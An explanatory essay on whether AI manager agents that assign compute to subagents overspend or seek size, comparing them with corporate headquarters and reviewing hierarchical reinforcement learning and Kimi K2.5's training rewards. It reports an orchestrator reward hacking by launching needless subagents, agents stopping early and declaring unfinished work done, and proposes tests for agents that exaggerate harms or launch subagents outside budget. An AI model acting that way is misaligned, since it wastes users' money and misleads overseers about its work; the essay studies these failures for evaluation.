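# Do manager agents that allocate resources among subagents drift toward empire building?

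## What a manager agent allocates and what would count as empire building

A manager agent is an AI agent that divides a task, launches other AI agents, called subagents, to do the parts, and decides how much compute each may use. Developers often call it an orchestrator. Each subagent reports back to the manager agent. Compute is the computing an agent uses, and it can be measured in tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write), steps, time or money.

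A manager agent's job resembles that of headquarters in a company with several divisions, where the chief executive and staff divide capital among the divisions. Economists have studied for decades how this goes wrong. One failure they describe is empire building, in which managers expand what they control beyond the point where it profits the owners, because they prefer to control more. A manager agent might do something similar with subagents. It might also spend too much because nobody charges it for compute, which can look the same from outside but calls for a different remedy.

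### From request to result

A manager agent asked to check 500 source files for the same security flaw first splits the work, perhaps into one job per file, and then launches subagents to do the jobs. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin et al., 2026), a benchmark for manager agents, describes each launch as a choice of the subagent's role, the language model that runs it, the tools it may use and the text it sees. The choice of model affects spending because larger models usually cost more per token.

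Gao and colleagues treat limits on steps, number of agents, delay and money as parts of one execution budget. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) presents a system in which a subagent works until either its own budget or the total budget runs out. The subagent then pauses and hands control back to the manager agent, which can change the subagent's task and resources and let it resume, or shut it down. At the end, the manager agent combines the subagents' reports into one answer.

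Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaves much of the allocation to the manager agent, within limits. The agent can decide turn by turn what to launch, or it can write a script in advance for a separate program to run. Hard caps limit how many subagents one scripted run may launch. Below those caps, an advisory guideline suggests how many subagents to use, but a prompt that calls for a different scale overrides it. Users can set a firmer limit in the request, and Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives "use 10k tokens" as an example.

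*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) proposed the manager agent as a research problem. The agent manages people as well as AI workers. It has to structure the work, assign workers, monitor them, revise the plan and keep the stakeholder informed. The paper models the setting as a partially observable stochastic game, in which several decision makers act on a shared situation, each seeing only part of it and having its own reward. The situation includes the tasks and their dependencies, the workers with their skills and cost rates, and the weights that the stakeholder puts on cost, speed and quality. The manager agent may see those weights only in part, and they may change midway. The agent is rewarded for completing the work, and its reward "can include" time and cost. If the reward leaves out cost, it gives the agent no reason to economise.

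The job is also hard to do well. Masters and colleagues built a simulator with 20 workflows and ran GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, as the manager agent in three ways. It scored 0.14 on goal completion when it picked actions at random, 0.31 when it reasoned step by step about what to do next, and 0.50 when it assigned every task to the most suitable worker at the start and then left the workers alone. Active management improved adherence to constraints (0.59 against 0.48), but the extra intervention seems to have reduced goal completion. A manager agent can therefore intervene too much because it manages poorly, even if it has no preference for managing.

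### Principals, agents and headquarters

Economists analyse delegation as a relation between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, human or not, who does it with some discretion. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined agency costs, roughly the losses a principal bears because the agent has interests of its own. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply the same analysis to a supervising AI agent and its subagents. They argue that the analysis matters when a subagent knows or does things the supervisor cannot observe and also has goals that differ from the supervisor's. Agency loss is the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does.

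In that account the supervisor is the principal. But a manager agent is also an agent for the user or company whose resources it spends. Corporate headquarters has the same two roles, since it answers to shareholders and oversees division managers. The manager agent may therefore spend the wrong total on the user's behalf, or its subagents may mislead it about how much each of them deserves, as division managers do when they lobby for capital.

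Economists call what a manager gains from running something, apart from what its owners gain, a private benefit. Jensen (1986) argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* that managers have incentives to grow their firms beyond the optimal size, because growth gives them control of more resources and tends to come with higher pay. A manager agent has no salary or career, so neither motive carries over directly. If it has a private benefit from size, training must have created it, on purpose or by accident.

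Divisions also last for years, and their managers remember how the previous budget round went, while most subagents exist for a single task. A manager agent can end a subagent without having to deal with the people in it, as headquarters must when it closes a division. But a manager agent resembles headquarters in the way that matters most for spending. Headquarters can move money from one division to another, which economists call the internal capital market, and a manager agent can do the same with compute.

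### Two subagents and a price

A small example shows exactly what "too much" means. A manager agent has two subagents, one weak and one strong. With *c* units of compute, the weak one produces output worth √*c* to the user, and the strong one produces output worth 3√*c*. Both have diminishing returns, so four times the compute gives twice the output. Each unit of compute costs the user 0.5.

The best allocation depends on the marginal return, the extra output from one more unit of compute. This is 1/(2√*c*) for the weak subagent and 3/(2√*c*) for the strong one. The manager agent should add compute to each until its marginal return falls to the price of 0.5, which happens at 1 unit for the weak subagent and 9 for the strong one. The best total is therefore 10 units, which produce an output of 1 + 9 = 10 and cost 5, leaving the user a net value of 5.

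| Total compute | Weak / strong | Output | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 / 9 | 10.0 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 2 / 18 | 14.1 | 10 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 5 / 5 | 8.9 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10 / 10 | 12.6 | 10 | 2.6 |

Spending 20 in the same ratio raises output to 14.1 but lowers net value to 4.1. The compute is still divided correctly, since both subagents have the same marginal return, but the total is too high because that return is now 0.35 and a unit still costs 0.5. Splitting 10 evenly keeps the total right but divides it badly, since the last unit yields 0.67 in the strong subagent and only 0.22 in the weak one. This is a cross-subsidy, because compute has moved from a subagent with high marginal returns to one with low marginal returns. In this example, it reduces the user's net value slightly more than doubling the budget does.

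Research on companies separates the same two errors. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000) considers two reasons why diversified companies might invest badly. They may give managers more money to overspend, and they may divide a given amount less well. Only overspending in total bears directly on empire building, because an executive can prop up a failing division without wanting a larger company, and wanting one doesn't stop an executive from ranking projects correctly.

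### Free compute and a taste for size

*AOrchestra* (2026) describes a system whose manager agent creates subagents as it needs them. The aim is task success, optionally minus cost multiplied by a weight λ. In the example, λ is 0.5. If the designer sets it to zero, compute is unpriced, meaning that its cost does not enter the goal or reward of the agent that spends it. A well-divided total of *T* units yields √(10*T*), which keeps rising as *T* grows, so the agent spends whatever its cap allows. It spends 20 units under a cap of 20 and 40 under a cap of 40, at which point the user's net value is zero.

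A manager agent that pays 0.5 a unit for compute but gets a private benefit of 0.15 from every unit under its control acts as if compute cost 0.35. It stops at a total of about 20, split about 2 and 18, which is almost exactly what the agent with free compute does under a cap of 20. The bill, the split and the output match, so nobody could tell the two agents apart from a log of past spending. If the user tightens the cap to 10 for both, both deliver the full net value of 5, and the results show no sign of either the missing price or the private benefit from size.

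A change in price separates the two agents. If the first is charged 0.5 a unit, it falls back to 10, which ends the problem. The second already pays and stays near 20. To reflect this difference, a strict definition of empire building needs two conditions. The agent must expand what it controls beyond the point where that benefits the principal, and it must do so because it prefers to control more. Overspending alone meets only the first condition. "Prefers" here describes what the agent picks when it has a choice, and implies nothing about feelings.

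An agent can want compute as a means to something else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how catastrophic failures might unfold, notes that computation can support an objective that does not treat acquisition as an end in itself. If adding options uses no resources and leaves the existing ones intact, it cannot lower the best achievable result. A manager agent might therefore keep spare subagents purely for the user's sake. The best test seems to be whose ends the surplus serves. Executives also want growth partly as a means to power and pay, and it still counts as empire building because those ends are their own and not the shareholders'.

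### Four tests

The first thing to test is whether a manager agent's spending exceeds its marginal value, because without overspending there is nothing to explain. An experimenter has to vary one manager agent's compute on the same task and measure how much the last units improved the result. Comparing different agents is a poor substitute. Gao and colleagues found that higher cost did not necessarily go with better performance on five of their eight kinds of task, but the runs came from different models, and a weak manager agent may simply spend more and achieve less. The experimenter also needs to know how much a better answer is worth to the user. If the user never said, an agent that seems to overspend may only have misjudged what the user wanted.

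A test for empire building should check whether a manager agent keeps overspending when it has a real incentive to stop. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) argues that an incentive counts only if it affects what the agent can do or the payoff it acts on. Su ran two language models on 60 tasks, 240 runs in all, and found that incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. A policy that changed the resources the agents worked with raised success on the hardest family of tasks from 0.60 to 1.00, at 4.8 times the cost. Su measured success, not thrift, so the result applies here only by analogy. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that a manager agent prefers size just because it keeps overspending after being told that compute is expensive. The price of compute should be part of the reward during training, or come out of a budget that the agent needs for something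 else.

Even when a manager agent is actually charged for the resources it allocates, one innocent explanation for overallocation remains. An agent that overestimates its subagents' output by 40 percent will also choose a total of about 20, and will keep choosing it while it is charged in full. Better information should correct this mistake about returns.

The most direct way to distinguish a preference for more subagents from a mistake is to test whether the agent chooses more of them when results are equal. The experimenter offers two ways of doing a task, one with three subagents and one with twelve, and makes clear that both will give the same answer. If the user pays for compute, a loyal agent chooses three. If compute is free, it has no reason to prefer either. The equal result must really be certain, though, or the agent may sensibly choose the larger team as insurance.

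*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) studied how twelve language models choose between investments. The models ranked the investments consistently, but moving an option to another place in the menu could change the value a model attached to it, and so could adding a clearly inferior third option. These shifts showed up in the choices only when a model was nearly indifferent between the options, as a manager agent would be in a test where large and small teams get equal results and compute is free. If the experimenter always lists the larger team first, a preference for the first option could be mistaken for a preference for larger teams. Rotating the order and repeating the choice many times should correct most of this problem.

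Resistance to a cut is evidence of empire building when the cut would help the user and the agent has the information to know it. Jensen observed that people in companies resist cuts that cancel their projects and threaten their careers, so the cuts often do not happen without a crisis. In the example, cutting a manager agent's allocation from 20 units to 10 raises the user's net value from 4.1 to 5. Cutting it further to 5 units lowers that value to about 4.6, so an agent that objects to the second cut is serving the user. Exaggerating the harm a cut would do would count as evidence of empire building, and so would launching subagents by a route that the budget does not cover.

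### Three things "drift" can mean

Drift is a change in how a manager agent spends resources over a course of training, across successive models or during a single long run. It counts as drift toward empire building only if the growth is in spending that free compute and honest mistakes cannot explain.

Training is often meant to change how a manager agent spends resources. *AOrchestra* includes a method for training the manager to split tasks and choose its subagents' capabilities better. If such an agent launches more subagents at the end of training than at the beginning, it may have learned where they help, or it may have learned that nobody counts them. Finding out requires running the tests on copies saved at different stages of training. Training could also plausibly produce a real preference for size. Buchanan and Foster used further training to give an open model a chosen attitude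 to risk, and there is no obvious reason the same process could not change attitudes to size.

When Masters and colleagues compared two generations of models on the same work, GPT-5 split tasks into smaller ones 14 times as often as GPT-4.1, released a few months earlier, and added 26 times as many links between tasks. GPT-4.1 used its turns for messages and status queries instead. This is a large change in how the models manage, but it is weak evidence of empire building, because GPT-5 also completed more of its goals and because splitting a task is not the same as devoting more resources to it.

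Within one long run, the manager agent may lose track of what the user asked for. Anthropic calls this goal drift and traces it to repeated summarising. When the conversation grows too long, the system condenses it, and details such as prohibitions can be lost. A spending limit stated only in a sentence early in the conversation could be lost this way, and the agent would then overspend even though its preferences had not changed. Anthropic also describes agents on long runs that do too little, stopping early and declaring the work done, for instance after 35 of the 50 items in a security review.

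## Why executives overspend, and why they may still divide money well

Jensen's theory of overspending starts from a conflict between executives who want money to build a larger company and shareholders who would rather have much of that money back. Its central idea is free cash flow, the cash left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. In the example of the two subagents, 10 units of compute cover everything worth doing at a price of 0.5. If the manager agent holds 20 units, the other 10 correspond to free cash flow.

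Executives acting for shareholders would pay the surplus out through dividends or share buybacks. Jensen gave several reasons why executives tend to keep it. Growth brings them power and higher pay, and it creates senior posts, which companies need if they reward middle managers mainly through promotion. Keeping the cash also spares executives some scrutiny, because if they paid it out, they would have to ask investors to fund the next project and explain what the money was for. Competition normally limits waste, because rivals with lower costs can charge less. But it is often weakest in businesses that earn far more than they need to keep going, and these also tend to have the most free cash flow.

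Jensen saw debt as a restraint on executives' spending. Executives can promise to pay out future cash by raising the dividend, but they can cut the dividend later. If the company instead borrows to buy back shares, it owes interest from then on, and lenders can take it to bankruptcy court if it fails to pay. This commits the cash before executives can spend it on anything else. Debt also has drawbacks, including the risk of bankruptcy. Jensen expected this restraint to matter less in fast-growing companies with many good projects and no spare cash, since they have to raise money from investors regularly anyway.

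The oil industry was Jensen's main example. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. Then consumption fell, and exploration became more expensive. Oil companies were still very profitable on average, but the marginal return on new exploration had dropped. They kept exploring anyway, and they bought companies in businesses they did not know, such as retailing and office equipment. Jensen cited estimates that their discoveries were worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for every dollar spent. Between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more exploration, while industrial companies' share prices tended to rise when they announced more investment.

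Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls Jensen's work on agency the cornerstone of modern corporate finance. The oil evidence is good evidence that companies spent too much, but weaker evidence of why. Executives who expected oil prices to recover would also have kept drilling, and Jensen conceded that the acquisitions failed partly because of bad luck.

### The bureau with the largest budget

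William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Defense Department, described a similar problem in government in 1971. In his model, a bureau supplies a service to a single sponsor, such as a legislature, which pays a lump sum for a promised amount of output. The bureau's head wants the largest budget possible. In *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (1983), Miller and Moe stress that the bureau in this model has an effective monopoly over information about what its output costs.

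A passive sponsor will pay whatever the output is worth to it, so the head of the bureau keeps promising more, usually until the budget only just covers the cost. Suppose a manager agent is the bureau and its user is the sponsor. In the two-subagent example, the manager reaches that point at 40 units, four times the best amount, and the user gains nothing. Every unit of compute still produces output and goes to the subagent that can use it best, so none is wasted in the everyday sense.

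Even a head who wants the largest budget has a reason to divide it well. Split evenly, *T* units are worth only √(8*T*), which equals their cost at 32 units. An even split would therefore reduce the largest budget the head could justify from 40 units to 32.

The main objection, made by the economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger in 1974, was that a head who spends the entire budget on output has nothing left for anything else. Her freedom comes from the gap between the budget and the lowest cost of producing the output, which economists call slack. Weimer (2013), in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, recalls that Niskanen was already uneasy about the model's most common case, in which the budget just covers the cost and the bureau produces too much, but efficiently. Niskanen revised the model in 1975. Civil servants cannot take slack home as income, so in the new version they take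 it as perks, including not having to push their staff very hard. They also hide it, since a sponsor who learned the true costs might cut the next budget.

The revision makes the theory more believable but harder to test, because a self-interested bureau may now either produce too much or produce a normal amount at too high a cost. McGuire (1981) made the first direct tests of the original model in *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies*. That model implied certain patterns in how demand for public services and public employees responds to prices, and existing research supported none of them. Weimer calls the wider evidence mixed and points out that any test has to assume something about how closely the sponsor monitors the bureau. Niskanen later allowed that some officials are zealots who want the bureau's output for its own sake.

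The model is probably most useful for explaining how much a spender can extract from a principal who doesn't know the costs. Many users of manager agents may be in that position, since they can't easily tell how much compute a task needed.

### Why an empire builder picks winners

Both theories concern total spending. Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, asked how headquarters divides a total it cannot increase. In his model, the company has more good projects than money, and headquarters can move cash between divisions, which a bank cannot do between its borrowers. Stein called this winner-picking. He wrote, in a line quoted by Brusco and Panunzi (2005), that "headquarters' job is to pick winners and losers in this competition."

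Headquarters can divide money well without being loyal to investors. Stein argues in a 1995 draft of his article that it has the incentive as well as the authority to move money, even when it has many conflicts of interest with investors. An executive who enjoys running a large company enjoys it more if the company is valuable. When she cannot get more capital, she does best for herself by putting what she has where it produces most.

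The same motive can make an executive overspend in total and still divide the money well. Suppose her private benefit is a tenth of everything her two divisions produce, and she has 10 units of capital. An even split gives her 0.89, and the best split, with 1 unit for the weaker division and 9 for the stronger, gives her 1.0. She chooses the best split, as her shareholders would. With 20 units she could get 1.41, so she will ask for 20 if anyone will supply them, although the shareholders would be worse off.

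The argument holds if the executive cares about the total amount of capital, regardless of which division gets it. A benefit of 0.15 per unit comes to 1.5 on any split of 10 units, so she will still choose the best split as long as she also puts some weight on output. But the argument fails if she favours one division. For example, an executive who values output in full but gets an extra 0.15 for each unit in the weak division only will raise that division's share from 1 unit to about 1.8. An executive who likes having many divisions might also keep poor ones open.

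Stein's executive also has to know which projects are good. The model implies that internal capital markets may sometimes work better when headquarters oversees a small and focused set of projects, presumably because similar projects are easier to rank. A manager agent would find it easier to rank 50 subagents working on the same kind of file than to compare a legal search with a programming job.

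Dividing money well therefore doesn't prove that an executive is loyal to shareholders, and dividing it unevenly doesn't prove disloyalty. *A q Theory of Internal Capital Markets* (Dai, Giroud and colleagues, 2024) models a company with two divisions that finds it expensive to raise outside money. When the company has plenty of cash, it favours the more productive division, as in Stein's model. When cash runs low, it favours the less risky one, even if headquarters cares only about shareholders, because running out would cost them so much. By the same logic, a manager agent near the end of its budget may be right to back a subagent that is sure to finish over one that might produce something better.

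Brusco and Panunzi point out that winner-picking leaves a puzzle. Companies that move money to its best use should be worth more, but stock markets tend to value diversified companies at a discount. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* argues that an ordinary conflict of interest between executives and shareholders gives no obvious reason to expect executives to systematically divide money badly. Economists trying to explain cross-subsidies have therefore looked at division managers instead.

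### Eleven companies with a windfall

An ideal test of whether executives overspend when they can would give companies money without giving them new opportunities. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, came close to this by studying lawsuit awards. They started with 110 companies that had won or lost awards between 1980 and 1986. They excluded small awards and lawsuits that might have changed the company's prospects, for instance by opening a market or removing a competitor, which left eleven winners. Most of the disputes concerned products the winner no longer made or misconduct that had ended. The median award, after taxes and legal fees, was worth 22 percent of the company's assets.

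These companies had little to invest in. At the median, investors valued the company at 52 cents for every dollar of assets on its books, which suggests that another dollar put into the business would have been worth less than a dollar. Loyal executives should have returned most of the money. Blanchard and colleagues tracked where it went:

| In the years after the award | Median, as a share of the award |
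|---|---|
| Extra investment in existing operations | 6% |
| Acquisitions | 101% |
| Extra dividends | 0% |
| Extra share buybacks | 15% |
| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | 16% |
| Increase in long-term debt | 15% |

A telephone equipment maker bought oil wells and a credit collection business, and a uranium company went into pilot training and turbine repairs. Blanchard and colleagues compared each company's value after three years with what it would have been if the money spent on research, investment and acquisitions had earned 10 percent elsewhere. The median company fell short by $31 million on their simplest measure, by $20 million on another, and by almost nothing on a third.

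This is good evidence of overspending, though the motive differs a little from wanting a bigger company. Several of the companies closed large parts of their old business after the award, and one dismissed 45 percent of its employees. Most buybacks removed large outside shareholders who might have challenged management. The three companies that made no significant acquisitions all merged with others within three years. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that executives mainly wanted their companies to survive and stay independent with themselves in charge. Holding a lot of cash makes a company an attractive takeover target, so executives can protect their positions by spending it, even on bad investments.

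Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that eleven companies, most of them doing poorly before they won, are too few to settle the question. Later research on cash windfalls suggests that managers' ownership affects how companies use the money. Companies whose managers held large stakes were the least likely to spend it on expansion and the most likely to pay down debt or keep it in reserve. Some evidence also suggested that companies previously short of money used the windfall to invest more, which their shareholders may have wanted.

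### Managers who were harder to remove

In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) studied a change in the threat of takeover instead of a change in cash. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. A buyer who acquired a large stake without the board's prior approval could not merge with the company or sell the company's assets for three to five years. Buyers often relied on such sales to finance a takeover. Executives covered by a law had less reason to fear for their jobs, so what they did next should show what they wanted.

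Each law applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their plants were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two plants in New York, one owned by a Delaware company and the other by a California company, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both plants faced the same local economy, but the law protected only the Delaware company's managers. The full data included about 224,000 yearly plant records from 1976 to 1995.

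After executives gained their new freedom, the yearly chance that a plant was new to its company, whether built or bought, fell by about 2 percentage points from a base of 6 to 7 percent. The chance that a company closed or sold a plant fell by about as much, from 9 percent. Overall size and capital spending did not change significantly, although executives who wanted bigger companies should have used their freedom to expand. Wages rose by about 1 percent for production workers and 4 percent for office staff, while productivity and the return on capital fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that the average manager wants a quiet life and avoids the trouble of both opening and closing plants.

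The one exception they found was that the number of people in head offices and other support sites grew by around 10 percent, which they call the only active empire building in their results. The evidence for this is weaker because the data come from four census years and the estimate doesn't control for local conditions.

Legal scholars have since questioned whether the laws gave executives any real protection. Companies already had a stronger defence called the poison pill, which dilutes a hostile bidder's stake by issuing rights to all other shareholders. Delaware's highest court approved the pill in 1985, and a board can usually adopt one within a day. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, found that accounting for court decisions and existing defences greatly changed the results of studies of these laws, though some effects remained.

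Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, then reworked Karpoff and Wittry's tests with newer statistical methods. Because states passed their laws in different years, the usual method partly compares newly covered companies with companies already covered, which can distort the result. Baker found little evidence that the laws had any consistent effect on company behaviour, a conclusion unchanged in the November 2025 version of the paper.

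Baker's tests use annual company accounts, so they do not directly retest what happened to plants. Other studies also support Bertrand and Mullainathan, finding that the share prices of covered companies fell by about half a percent on average, suggesting that investors thought the laws mattered. But if the laws did little, they did not give executives more freedom, and the lack of growth is not evidence about what executives would do with it. That would weaken the case for the quiet life without strengthening the case for empire building.

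### The conditions for overspending

Jensen's kind of overspending requires slack, meaning resources beyond what the good projects can absorb. This may be why the two lines of evidence differ. Blanchard and colleagues picked companies that had just received a large sum, while Bertrand and Mullainathan looked at companies in general, many of which may have had little to spare. Slack doesn't always lead to overspending, though. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* notes that companies in the phase of life when they distribute cash to shareholders dominate public stock markets, both by value and by earnings.

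For executives to overspend, they must also gain something by keeping the money, and what they gain affects how they spend it. Executives who want independence can end up making acquisitions, while those who want a quiet life can end up raising wages to keep peace with the staff. Overspending is empire building only when the private benefit comes from size. A manager agent's closest equivalent to seeking a quiet life might be stopping early and reporting the work as finished.

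Finally, executives can overspend only if outsiders are unable or unwilling to step in. Jensen described how Phillips and Unocal, two oil companies under threat of takeover, borrowed heavily, bought back shares and cut spending. A third, Arco, did the same voluntarily. Their shareholders gained between 20 and 35 percent of the companies' market value, although none of the three was taken over.

A manager agent has slack whenever its cap exceeds what the task can use, and discipline is weak if the user sees only the final answer. If the agent also isn't charged for compute, it can overspend even without a private benefit from size. Executives are partly in the same position, because other people bear most of the cost of their spending. In a sample of large public companies that Bertrand and Mullainathan cite, 90 percent of chief executives owned less than 5 percent of the company. It is therefore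 hard to tell from company evidence whether executives overspend because they like size or because they bear little of the cost. Developers can vary these two factors independently when they train a manager agent.

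## How training determines what a manager agent spends

A developer who trains a manager agent also sets, on purpose or by default, how much the agent is penalized for the compute its subagents use. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things, receives a numerical reward for the result and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. A reward that ignores the subagents' compute gives the manager no incentive to save it, and one that rises with the number of subagents gives the manager an incentive to add them even when the task doesn't need them.

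### Subordinates who only obey

Researchers studied hierarchical reinforcement learning long before language models could delegate. In this approach, an upper policy (a rule for choosing actions) sets goals and lower policies carry them out. Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, built such a hierarchy to find a goal in a maze. The top manager worked with a few large regions of the maze and set which one the level below should reach. Managers at each lower level worked with smaller regions and set narrower goals, down to the bottom level, which moved one square at a time.

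Managers in this system reward their sub-managers for obeying, whether or not the order serves the goal at the top. A sub-manager earns its reward for reaching the region it was sent to, even if that was the wrong region, and earns nothing if it ignores its orders and happens to find the exit. Dayan and Hinton called this reward hiding and paired it with information hiding, where each manager sees only as much detail as its own choices require. Under these rules, a sub-manager can learn to reach a region well before any manager above it has learned which region is worth reaching. The hierarchy explored the maze more efficiently than an ordinary single-level learner.

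A feudal manager cannot build an empire, because the designer fixes the number of sub-managers. But it has little reason to use them sparingly. The rewards it gives them are not drawn from any budget, and their work reduces its own reward only if it delays the result. Sub-managers are rewarded for obedience whether or not the task is useful, so they have no reason to object to a pointless one, as a division manager in a company might.

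*FeUdal Networks* (Vezhnevets et al., 2017), a neural-network version of feudal reinforcement learning, relaxed the rule by rewarding the lower level both for following the manager's goals and for the task itself. The task reward gives the subordinate some reason to depart from a wasteful order.

### Options and the price of changing course

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) described delegation differently, in terms of options. An option is a course of action with a rule for where it can start, a policy to follow while it lasts and a rule for when it ends. "Walk to the door" is an option that can start anywhere in a room and ends at the door. The upper policy picks an option, waits for it to end and then picks another.

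In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2017) presented a way to learn options from the task reward instead of writing them by hand. Options learned this way tend to degenerate. Some shrink to a single step, which leaves the upper policy making every decision. Sometimes one option takes over the whole task, and the upper policy has nothing left to do. The task reward doesn't prevent either outcome, because a sequence of single steps can produce any behaviour that longer options can, and so can one sufficiently flexible option.

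Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy in *When Waiting Is Not an Option*. They penalized the agent each time it ended an option and chose again. The penalty, called a deliberation cost, stands in for the time and computing that a decision takes. Roughly, the agent then switches only when it expects to gain more than the penalty. If carrying on is worth 5.0 and the alternative is worth 5.1, the agent switches when there is no penalty and carries on when the penalty is 0.2. In experiments on Atari video games, a higher penalty made options last longer.

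When reconsidering carries no penalty, even the smallest expected gain justifies it, so an upper policy can reconsider at every step without having any preference for control. A penalty for reconsidering has to be about the right size, since a very high one would favour a single option that never ends, even where a switch would help. The penalty also covers only the manager's own interventions, not what the subordinates use while an option runs, so a manager agent that can launch subagents needs a second penalty for that use.

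### Kimi K2.5 and the bonus for launching subagents

There is little public evidence about how companies train manager agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) collects 84 works published up to May 2026, and the clearest public example it found of a trained manager agent is the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run subagents, but neither company has said publicly whether it trains its models to coordinate them.

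In early 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, a model that can direct up to 100 subagents. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), describes a training method in which only the manager agent learns. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the manager receives their results as information, much like search results. Moonshot froze them because training the subagents alongside the manager would have been unstable and would have made credit hard to assign, since a right or wrong final answer does not show which subagents worked well. Because the subagents are frozen, they also cannot learn to compete for compute.

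The manager agent's reward has three parts:

*r* = λ₁ · *r*(parallel) + λ₂ · *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The first part of the reward gives the manager a bonus for launching subagents. The second is a bonus that depends on the share of subagents that finish their work, and the last part measures how well the system completed the task. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two bonuses count, and Moonshot reduced both weights to zero over the course of training.

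Moonshot added the launching bonus to prevent what it calls serial collapse, in which the manager agent settles into doing everything itself. Kimi's announcement of the model describes this as a common failure. Suppose a single agent succeeds 60 percent of the time, and an untrained manager splits jobs so badly that two subagents succeed only 50 percent of the time. Training will push the manager toward working alone before it has learned to split jobs well. Serial collapse is the opposite of empire building and resembles the single option that takes over a whole task.

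The bonus created a new problem, because a manager agent can collect it by launching many subagents without dividing the work meaningfully. This greatly increases the measures of parallel work but does little for the task. *Kimi K2.5* calls this spurious parallelism and classifies it as reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The finishing bonus was meant to counter this, since subagents with no workable job presumably finish less often.

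The finishing bonus probably blocks only the simplest version of the trick. Like the feudal rule, it rewards a completed subtask whether or not the subtask helped, but here the manager gets the reward. A manager could therefore keep its finish rate high by handing out trivial subtasks. This may be one reason to phase out both bonuses and leave only the performance reward at the end.

Spurious parallelism is the closest thing to empire building in the published accounts of training, but the developers themselves wrote the private benefit into the reward. Zhang lists "parallelism speedup" among the things that rewards for manager agents can target, and a reward for speed would favor only subagents that save time. Moonshot's "instantiation reward" is given for launching subagents. Executives whose pay depended on the number of employees would likewise be expected to hire more. The episode is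 good evidence that size-seeking appears quickly when the reward includes size. It gives no reason to think that size-seeking appears without such a reward, because Moonshot added the bonus to correct too little delegation.

### Subagents that cost nothing if they finish in time

Moonshot also limited how long the manager agent could take, measured in critical steps. In each stage of a run, the manager acts, usually for one step, and may launch subagents that work at the same time. The critical steps for a stage are the manager's steps plus those of the slowest subagent, and the total for the run is the sum over all stages.

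Suppose a job has 60 files that take one step each. A single subagent needs 60 steps, so the run takes 61 critical steps, counting one for the manager. Six subagents with ten files each reduce that to 11. If the manager launches 18 subagents, three separately checking each batch of ten, the subagents take 180 steps in total, but the run still takes 11 critical steps.

*Kimi K2.5* notes that excessive subtasks bring little benefit under this measure if they do not shorten the slowest branch. They also bring no penalty, as long as none of the extra subagents is the slowest. If triple-checking the files raises accuracy even slightly, the performance reward therefore favours it, although a user who pays by the token is charged three times as much for them.

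The training tasks also encouraged delegation. Moonshot wrote prompts that called for wide searches across many independent sources, or for several lines of reasoning at once, and added tasks such as reading long documents and downloading large numbers of files. A single agent working through these in sequence would have struggled to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls. Delegating was therefore the easiest way for the manager agent to succeed, even though the prompts included no instruction to do so.

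The amount of parallel work rose gradually during training, alongside accuracy. The two bonuses were probably not the only cause, since their weights were falling to zero over the same period. The time limit and the tasks would have favoured delegation throughout. Much of this drift may have been useful learning. On a later benchmark, Gao and colleagues found that K2.5 had the highest rate of parallel work but not the largest time saving.

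Moonshot did reward the model for staying within a token budget during reinforcement learning. *Kimi K2.5* describes a method called Toggle, which alternates between two phases. In one phase, if the model already solves a problem often enough, a correct answer earns the reward only if it fits within the budget, which Moonshot set from the lengths of the model's own correct answers. In the other phase, the budget does not apply. On an earlier model, Toggle cut output by 25 to 30 percent with a negligible effect on performance.

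The description does not state that this budget includes the subagents' tokens. The formula measures the length of the response being trained, and the method excludes the subagents' work from training. If the budget covers only the manager agent's own tokens, the manager can stay within it by delegating. A company would create the same incentive if it charged headquarters for its own staff but not for the capital headquarters hands out.

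Moonshot appears to have kept the general approach. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* says the same training method produced K2.6, a later model that can direct up to 300 subagents.

### One to four subagents

An example shows why removing the bonus does not make a manager agent thrifty. Suppose a task succeeds with probability 0.60, 0.70, 0.74 or 0.75 when the manager uses one, two, three or four subagents. A success is worth 1 to the user, and each subagent costs 0.05. An optional bonus adds 0.02 for each subagent after the first.

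| Subagents | Success only | Success minus cost | Success plus bonus | Success plus bonus minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.70 | **0.60** | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.78 | **0.63** |
| 4 | **0.75** | 0.55 | **0.81** | 0.61 |

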